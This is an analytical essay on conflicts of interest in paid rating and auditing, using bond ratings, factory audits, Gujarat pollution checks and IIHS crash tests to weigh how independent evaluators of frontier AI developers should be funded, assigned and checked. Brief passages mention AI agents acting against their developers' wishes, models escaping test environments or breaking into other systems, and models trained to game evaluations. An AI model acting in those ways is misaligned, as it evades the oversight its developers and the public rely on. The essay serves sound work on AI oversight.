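Scholl relies heavily on the failure of mortgage ratings before 2008, when banks could switch to a more compliant agency. He concludes that doing more than the minimum would be "bad business" for IVOs. This is too strong as a general rule, because ordinary corporate ratings held up fairly well even though issuers paid for them, and social audits paid for by factories recorded only 8% fewer violations than those paid for by others.

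The comparison with mortgage ratings fits AI better than it fits most industries. Those ratings went wrong where agencies had a few very large clients, short records and private data, and an auditor of frontier developers would face all three. Accounting offers only limited reassurance. Scholl notes that regulators fined the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, just $745,000, and that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. A state with three competent IVOs would be similarly reluctant to shut one down.

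Whether developers prefer lax IVOs also depends on how much a certificate reduces the damages they expect to pay. Suppose a strict check costs $5 million and a lax one $1 million, and a certificate from any IVO cuts expected damages by $50 million. The lax check then leaves the developer $49 million ahead, and the strict one $45 million. But if courts look at how good the check was, a lax certificate might cut expected damages by only $10 million. The lax check would then leave the developer $9 million ahead, compared with $45 million for the strict one.

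SB 813 treats an audit as ordinary evidence. This is better than the automatic defence in the early draft because it gives a careful developer some reason to hire a careful independent verification organisation (IVO). But it works only if injured people sue, courts can tell a good audit from a bad one, and damages are large enough to influence developers. A developer that expects little benefit from an audit can also decline to have one.

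### Random assignment does not have to end competition

Scholl thinks the plan fails whether developers choose their IVO or have one assigned at random. Developers who choose may pick the easiest IVO. Random assignment would prevent that, but he argues it would also remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation, since an IVO would get the same work whether its tests were good or bad.

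He is right about pure random assignment at a fixed fee, where an IVO that invents a better test gets no extra clients and one that cuts corners saves money. But random assignment only removes competition for the developers' favour. IVOs could still compete on accuracy if whoever assigns the work rewards it. The Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random and then paid the most accurate half 50% more than the least accurate quarter. California could similarly give more accurate IVOs more work. Of ten evaluations, it could give five to the most accurate IVO, three to the next and two to the last, then draw lots to decide which developers each IVO evaluates.

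An IVO's accuracy can be hard to measure. A second team could rerun a test of a model's hacking ability, but would find it much harder to check a judgement about whether managers would ignore a warning. If the state can't tell which IVO was more accurate, it might reward the most alarming or the longest reports. Expertise is also scarce. If only three IVOs are qualified, random assignment may give an evaluator of biological risks a job that needs a specialist in deceptive models, unless the state first sorts the work by subject.

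The conflict Scholl found between independence and innovation is real but avoidable. Hadfield, one of the plan's originators, was among the four experts behind California's November report, which nevertheless recommended considering state assignment.

### Who would pay into a common fund

Assigning evaluators stops developers from choosing their own, but does not settle who pays. Several proposals would have developers pay into a fund that then pays the evaluators, as in the Gujarat experiment. The most detailed is *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). Each AI company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for the largest. A non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would have to stop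 assessing a company after a set period, and could report interference through a protected channel.

Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists also wants to include governments. Anthropic also favours pooled or government money in the long term.

| Proposal | Who contributes | Who allocates the money | Main open question |
|---|---|---|---|
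| Koivula and Tlaie | AI companies, perhaps with donors | Independent non-profit | Can a large contributor leave? |
| Siegel-Singh | AI companies and governments | Not specified | Who would choose the evaluators? |
| Anthropic | Pooled or government sources, in the long term | Not specified | When would the change happen? |

A voluntary fund can have the same conflict of interest it is meant to remove. Suppose five companies contribute $50 million, $30 million, $20 million, $10 million and $10 million. The largest contributor supplies 42% of the money, so if it dislikes a report and threatens to leave, the fund's managers have much the same problem as an auditor about to lose its main client. A legal duty to contribute would solve this, which is a good reason to involve governments even if they contribute no money.

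The formula may also miss some developers. A company that builds its own data centres has high capital spending, but one that rents computing power from a cloud provider may record most of the cost as an operating expense. Two companies training equally dangerous models could then owe very different amounts. A charge based on the computing power used for training would be fairer.

Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from the German inspection bodies known as TÜV. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The precedent is encouraging, but these entrepreneurs owned the boilers, so an explosion would wreck their own property, and their association would lose money if its inspectors missed a fault. An AI disaster could harm anyone. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will eventually offer lower premiums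 to companies with credible assessments, but acknowledge that this would require strong liability laws and that global risks are hard to insure. TÜV bodies also don't always do good work outside engineering, as TÜV Rheinland's audit at Rana Plaza suggests.

Evaluators need computing power as well as staff. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, posted by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. A fund that covered staff but not computing would leave evaluators dependent on gifts from the companies they assess. Developers could also still refuse access, so a government would have to combine the fund with a legal right of access.

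### When the law invites the minimum

Even a well-funded compulsory audit could be shallow. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Jefferson Public Radio's report that organisations tend to do only what they must when a law requires an assessment. That can make it harder for assessors to get the cooperation they need to bring about deeper changes. A legal department that invites evaluators in to meet a yearly deadline may show them only what the statute lists, and not the awkward results that an engineer worried about the model would show them.

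Bauer-Kahan takes the opposite view, that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing just for show. Each view could be right about different companies. Four of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index did not answer its survey, and a law could make such companies accept an audit they would not volunteer for. Anthropic already gives METR more access than Illinois requires for audits, and could cite the law if it wanted to give less.

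Legislators can reduce this risk by setting a meaningful minimum standard. Gujarat's original audits were also compulsory, but many were unreliable, partly because the state hardly read them. Illinois officials who receive redacted reports in 2028 will need staff who can understand them and the authority to ask what was redacted.

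## What the cases share and where they differ

Rated firms provide at least some of the funding in seven of the eight cases below, but few of the raters' judgments are regularly checked against later outcomes. The Gujarat row describes the system before the experiment, and the last row describes the Illinois Act.

| Case | Who pays | Who chooses the rater | Main evidence | Check against outcomes | Who controls publication | Main distortion found |
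|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond ratings | Issuer | Issuer | Accounts, models, a committee's judgement | Defaults, often years later | Agency, but the issuer decides which ratings to buy | Leniency and shopping |
| Social audits | Brand, factory or agent | Usually the brand | Short visits, payrolls, interviews | Rarely, except after disasters | Client | Missed violations, false payrolls |
| Gujarat pollution audits | Plant | Plant | Pollution samples | None until the economists' backchecks | Auditor reports to the regulator | False passes just under the limit |
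| B Corp and ISO/IEC 42001 | Certified company | Company, for ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, records, interviews | No | Certifier and company, often little beyond the certificate | Paper compliance |
| BBB and Leapfrog | Accredited businesses; buyers of Leapfrog's data and logo | Rater grades firms unasked | Complaints; federal data and a survey | Partly, for hospitals | Rater | Points for dues; penalties for unanswered surveys |
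| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Rater grades firms unasked | Company documents, survey, benchmarks | No | Rater | Credit for documents |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer pays some, others fund themselves | Developer | Internal data, tests, staff | No | Evaluator, subject to redaction or approval | None measured; evaluators report pressure to keep access |
| Compulsory AI audits | Developer | Developer | Documents and controls | Not required | Developer | None yet, as audits start in 2028 |

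### Errors that grow with the client's value

If fees distort ratings, they should raise them most for the clients who bring in the most money. Bond ratings fit this pattern. When S&P began charging issuers, it gave higher ratings only to bonds likely to earn it larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

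The social audits suggest that the prospect of future work influences auditors more than the payment itself. Auditors recorded only 8% fewer violations when factories or agents paid for the audit, and those factories had little say over who audited them next. In Gujarat, where a plant could replace its auditor, auditors passed about two-thirds of the readings that should have failed. These figures measure different things and can't be compared directly, but the contrast is consistent with the idea that auditors mainly fear losing the client.

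Firms that pay for ratings usually shop for them too, because they can decline to buy a bad one. But a firm can also shop without paying. An AI developer that invites four unpaid evaluators and keeps the right to approve their reports could publish the two it likes and withhold the rest. SecureBio, for instance, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, though there is no evidence that Anthropic has blocked a report.

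### Distortions that need no fee

Changing who pays for audits would not end paper compliance. If a charity paid for every ISO/IEC 42001 audit, the auditors would still read the same policies and sample the same records. The unpaid reviewers of the AI Safety Index also have to work largely from documents, signatures and survey answers.

Grade boundaries and danger thresholds can cause problems even when no fee is involved. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had set that threshold and was also the first to judge whether its models had crossed it. A company that does both has a reason to decide a close case in its own favour, whoever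 pays the outside reviewer.

An unpaid evaluator may also soften a report to keep its access, or because it has come to see things as the company does. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment. This should help METR find problems, but it also brings METR closer to the people whose work it judges. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, because the same audit firms reported more violations when their incentives changed.

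A rater's own cause can make its grades too generous or too harsh. B Lab wanted multinationals to join its movement, which gave it a reason to be generous. Leapfrog wanted more hospitals to answer its survey and gave very low scores to those that refused. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for regulation, so low grades may help its case.

### Crash tests that insurers pay for

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American non-profit that crashes cars and rates how well they protect people. According to IIHS's *Member groups*, car insurers and insurance associations fund it entirely. Insurers pay claims when people get hurt, so rating a dangerous car as safe costs them money. They therefore have little reason to overrate a carmaker's cars, although they may want more safety equipment than buyers do, since buyers pay for it.

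The Institute rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its "small overlap" test, introduced in 2012, a quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour, as it might hit a tree or pole. Engineers measure how far the structure pushes into the cabin and what happens to a dummy in the driver's seat. They also judge how well the seat belt and airbags controlled the dummy's movement.

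Two studies by the Institute compared its ratings with driver deaths in real crashes. *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) covers frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, and *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011) covers side crashes from 2000 to 2009. The table shows how much lower a driver's risk of death was than in a car rated poor.

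| Rating | Small overlap test, all frontal crashes | Side test, left-side crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 12% | 70% |
| Acceptable | 11% | 64% |
| Marginal | 5% | 49% |

The 12% reduction probably understates how well the small overlap rating predicts outcomes in the crashes it is meant to represent. Federal crash records do not identify small overlap crashes, so the researchers had to count every frontal crash. The Institute had earlier found that small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good ratings in an older frontal test. If all the benefit came from small overlap crashes, a 12% reduction overall would mean a reduction of about 48% in those crashes.

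The people who ran these studies had an interest in showing that the tests work. Both studies adjusted for the driver's age and sex and for the car's type and weight, but safer cars may also attract more careful drivers. The frontal study counts deaths per crash, so drivers who avoid crashes do not make their cars look safer, but drivers who crash at lower speeds still could.

The middle grades are less informative. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* found that good and acceptable cars differed by only one percentage point, and that the advantage of marginal cars over poor ones was not statistically significant. An earlier study of a different frontal test, *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005), found a clear trend towards fewer deaths in better-rated cars. But the trend was not uniform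 across types of car, and the death rates of acceptable and marginal cars did not always fall between those of good and poor ones. A carmaker that moves a model from acceptable to good can advertise a better grade, but drivers may be hardly any safer.

### Stronger on the side the Institute tested

For its first few years, the small overlap test covered only the driver's side. In 2016 the Institute ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

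The Toyota RAV4 was the poor one. Its structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side, and its door opened. When engineers removed the bumper covers, they could see that the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had different structures on the two sides. Two other cars looked symmetrical but also did much worse on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side. The remaining three had fairly similar structures on both sides.

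An older frontal test, which covers 40% of the car's width, helps explain the gap. The RAV4 did well when the Institute ran that test on the passenger's side. Other organisations run the 40% test in countries where the driver sits on the right, so a company that sells the same model worldwide needs both sides to pass. Only the Institute ran the small overlap test, so companies needed only one side to do well in it.

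The carmakers had not cheated, and their improvements protected drivers. The Institute had even encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly, because every car on the road has a driver but not always a passenger (IIHS, 2017). But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, and a buyer who saw a good rating could easily have assumed that it covered both front seats.

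The Institute then began to rate the passenger's side. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that no car in the first group rated had a poor or marginal structure, and suggests that automakers had taken the 2016 results as a warning. The comparison is rough because the 2017 group was not the same seven SUVs tested in 2016. By 2023, though, virtually every car the Institute tested earned a good rating on both sides.

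When nearly every car gets the top rating, the rating no longer helps a buyer choose. The Institute responds by making its tests harder, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. It now runs a side test at higher speed with a heavier barrier, and has added a second dummy, in the back seat, to one of its frontal tests. A rater can also learn what its good ratings miss by studying failures, as the Institute does. *Occurrence of serious injury in real-world side impacts* (2015) examined crashes in which people were seriously injured in cars with good side ratings.

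### What carries over to AI developers

In one respect, AI models are easier to measure a second time than pollution, because a saved copy of a model stays the same. A second team could repeat a hacking test on it a month later, whereas the waste water an auditor sampled at a factory has flowed away by the time a second engineer arrives. The developer would have to keep the copy and let the team use it, and the team would need to run the test many times because a model's answers vary by chance.

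Judgements about a company are harder to repeat. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to read it. If a second evaluator disagreed with METR, that would therefore prove little about either evaluator.

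Crash ratings can be compared with deaths because many people drive the same model and some of them die every year. Bond investors can also learn from defaults without losing everything. Catastrophic AI failures may be far too rare for such a comparison. Suppose a strict evaluator and a lax one each oversee five developers for ten years. Each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year under the strict evaluator and a 3% chance under the lax one. On average, the ten developers would cause two catastrophes over the decade, but there would be about a 38% chance that the strict evaluator's developers caused at least as many as the lax one's.

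Smaller incidents happen more often, so evaluators could use them the way the Institute uses injuries in cars with good ratings. When a model escapes its test environment or breaks into another company's systems, someone could ask which evaluator had examined it and whether the tests should have revealed the danger. But outsiders often depend on the developer to detect and disclose such incidents, whereas police and hospitals record car crashes whether or not the carmaker wants them to.

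AI models also change faster than outcome data can arrive. IIHS's *Driver death rates* explains that complete registration figures usually appear about two years after a model year, and data on deaths about nine months after the end of each calendar year. This delay is tolerable for cars because, unless the maker has fundamentally redesigned a car, last year's results are a good guide to this year's version. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models 16 weeks later, on 5 November, when Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even an accurate review of the July models can therefore be a poor guide to the models the company is using in November.

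Tests can become outdated too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The Institute can make a barrier heavier once every car passes, but an evaluator whose tests have become too easy for AI models has to invent harder ones while the models keep improving.

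Few people are qualified to audit AI developers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms for the 473 plants in the experiment, whereas METR is the only organisation that works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Featured Research* lists four reviews or tests of Anthropic's work between October 2025 and May 2026. In the social audits, teams with a returning auditor recorded 4% fewer violations, so rotating auditors would be sensible. But an AI developer that replaces METR has few comparable organisations to choose from.

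Six people may also be too few for the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that METR's team will spend most of its capacity just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. He notes that large banks get whole teams of examiners, whose members rotate. Krell's company sells security services and might benefit from demand for bigger audits, but his objection is plausible, because a small team has to sample and may miss problems in the work it never reaches.

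How much of the evidence stays secret depends on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. It states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In November, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR took no fee in either case. The November report dealt with methods that rivals might copy, which probably explains much of the difference. Evaluators may therefore find it hardest to show their evidence on the subjects where developers compete most closely.

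### Remedies in order of evidence

The order below reflects how well the evidence supports each remedy, and a remedy near the bottom could still turn out to work well.

| Remedy | Best evidence | How far the cases test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Backchecks | Gujarat's 80% fall in false passes | In a bundle, with some weaker separate evidence |
| 2. Outcome-based measures | Crash ratings and deaths; Surat's pollution market | Separately, but not as a cure for lenient raters |
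| 3. Third-party assignment | Gujarat | Only in a bundle |
| 4. Fixed fees | Gujarat | Only in a bundle |
| 5. Publication rights | Bangladesh Accord; Maharashtra's star ratings | Publishing results, but not the rater's right to publish |
| 6. Limits on other business | Studies of the conflict of interest | Not at all |

Backchecks come first because the Gujarat data include some evidence for them separately from the rest of the package, though that evidence did not come from randomized comparisons. They are also the most direct remedy for leniency, but they do much less about paper compliance if the second auditor reads the same documents as the first.

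The evidence on outcome-based measures comes from more places, but less of it concerns how raters behave. Crash ratings track deaths, and carmakers improved their cars to earn better ones. In Surat, a randomised trial found that plants polluted less when they had to trade permits based on live readings from their chimneys. The agencies that rated CDOs inflated their ratings even though they knew defaults would eventually reveal the bad ones, which shows the limits of waiting for outcomes. AI evaluators would have to rely on repeated tests instead of waiting for a catastrophe, and developers might train their models to do well on those tests, just as carmakers strengthened the driver's side for crash tests.

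The same randomised evidence supports both third-party assignment and fixed fees. Assignment ranks higher because Duflo and colleagues argue that fixed pay from a central pool would be unlikely to work without assignment. With only a handful of AI evaluators, random assignment would protect less against informal pressure, because an evaluator would expect to be assigned to the same developer again soon.

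Fixed fees stop a firm from paying more for a better result, but they do not make an auditor do the work. Duflo and colleagues cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. An AI evaluator on a generous fixed fee might likewise do a thorough job only if somebody checked its work.

The evidence on publication mostly concerns whether publishing results helps, not whether the rater should control what it publishes. The regulator in the Indian state of Maharashtra rated large plants from one to five stars, based on government tests of their emissions, and published the ratings on a website. J-PAL reports that, in the pilot results, plants with public ratings were more likely to receive a notice that could lead to legal action. This suggests publication can make a regulator act, but it does not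 show the plants polluted less. The Bangladesh Accord also published its inspection reports, but it changed the payer, the scope and the brands' legal duties at the same time, so the effect of publication is hard to isolate.

An evaluator's right to publish could matter even when some evidence is redacted. In its November report, METR was able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the report relies on evidence they can't check. Nobody has compared this arrangement with one in which the evaluator must keep quiet about redactions.

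Limits on other business come last because researchers have documented the problem but haven't tested the limits in any of these cases. Duflo and colleagues note that American laws already restrict the other services that auditors and rating agencies may sell to the firms they judge. Such a limit would clearly affect Accenture, which has a large business partnership with Anthropic, but it would do nothing about METR, which depends on Anthropic mainly for access.
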